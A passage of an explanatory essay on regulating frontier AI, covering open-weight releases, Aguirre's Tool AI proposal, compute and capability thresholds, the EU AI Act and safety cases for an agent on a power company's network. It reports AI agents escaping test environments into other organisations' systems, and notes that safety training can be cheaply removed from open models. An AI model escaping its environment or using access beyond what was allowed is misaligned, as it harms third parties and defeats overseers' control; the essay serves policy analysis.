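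Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November. Anyone can now download and alter them, and Moonshot can't monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an older open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Removing material from the training data should be somewhat harder to reverse. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse what it can still do, but an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which someone with a collection of hacking guides could do.

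### Barring a combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes an approach that falls between the two strategies. It argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and high intelligence. Aguirre would bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best people. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three. For example, a chess program is highly intelligent but lacks generality, while a chatbot that waits for instructions can be both intelligent and general but lacks autonomy.

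To enforce this, he proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, with controls built into the chips. Only a handful of companies make these specialised chips, which makes the proposal more practical. Developers whose systems combined the three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability.

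The proposal sacrifices fewer benefits than a general ceiling because it leaves most scientific uses alone. Its weakness is that a customer can make a general and highly intelligent model autonomous by running it as an agent. The proposal would therefore have to rely mostly on its caps on computing, which become less effective as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

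Aguirre's test also addresses loss of control better than misuse. A narrow program for designing viruses, with no autonomy, would pass it. The separate rules he proposes, which get stricter as risk increases, would have to cover such a program.

### What sets off a rule

Rules for AI can be based on the computing power behind a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using computing power only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure in advance but a poor guide to danger. They recommend using a model's capabilities to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards. Ideally, that decision would be based on the risk itself, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. But nobody can yet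 estimate the risks of AI nearly that well.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold calls for tighter security and more restrictions on how the company offers the model, though it doesn't necessarily stop development. Much of the response to a new capability is therefore to limit access to the model.

The EU's AI Act bases some rules on the computing used to train a model and others on how the AI is used. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and gives the developer extra duties. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model just over that threshold in 2024 could be matched two years later by one trained with a ninth as much computing, which would fall below the threshold. The rules for AI in critical infrastructure,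 by contrast, depend on use. Such rules are well suited to withholding control, since the same model can face strict duties in a power station and few in a school. But they do little against criminals, who won't declare what they are using the model for.

It is less clear which of these rules apply while a company is still testing a model. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

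Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but that exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent breaking into a real company's network is in real-world conditions in the ordinary sense. The lawyers could answer that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape is not. A test of a model already on sale would be harder to exempt.

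If the exemption does apply, the Act leaves a gap before a model is sold or put into use. A model may be most dangerous in that period, because testers often switch off its safeguards.

### "It cannot" and "we prevent it"

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power often ask for a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI and distinguishes claims about a system's capabilities from claims about constraints on it. An electricity company could make either kind of claim about an agent that works in its office network.

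The company could use tests to argue that the agent can't find a way from the office network to the grid's switches. If the agent failed in all 300 attempts, and any successes would occur at random, the company could be 95% confident that the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. But an agent that tried 10,000 times a year might still get through up to 100 times. The result also holds only for that agent, with the tools and instructions it had in the test. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's supplier may update it outside the company's control, and an update could immediately make the evidence worthless.

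Alternatively, the company could argue that the agent can't reach the switches, however clever it is, because nothing connects them to the office network. The evidence would then be about cables and equipment, and most of it would still apply if the company changed the model. It would stop being valid if an engineer connected the switches to the network with a new cable, but the company can check for that.

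Many claims of prevention also assume inability, without saying so. A company that relies on software to keep an agent out is assuming that the agent can't find a flaw in that software. As models get better at hacking, both kinds of claim will weaken, except where prevention relies on physical separation or hard limits on equipment.

For misuse, the choice between the two arguments depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can argue that it checks its customers, watches for attacks and closes accounts. Moonshot can't argue this for the downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it would have to show that the model can't do serious harm. The model's score of 81% on a hacking test makes that hard to show. The people who run the computers under attack have to provide the rest of the defence.
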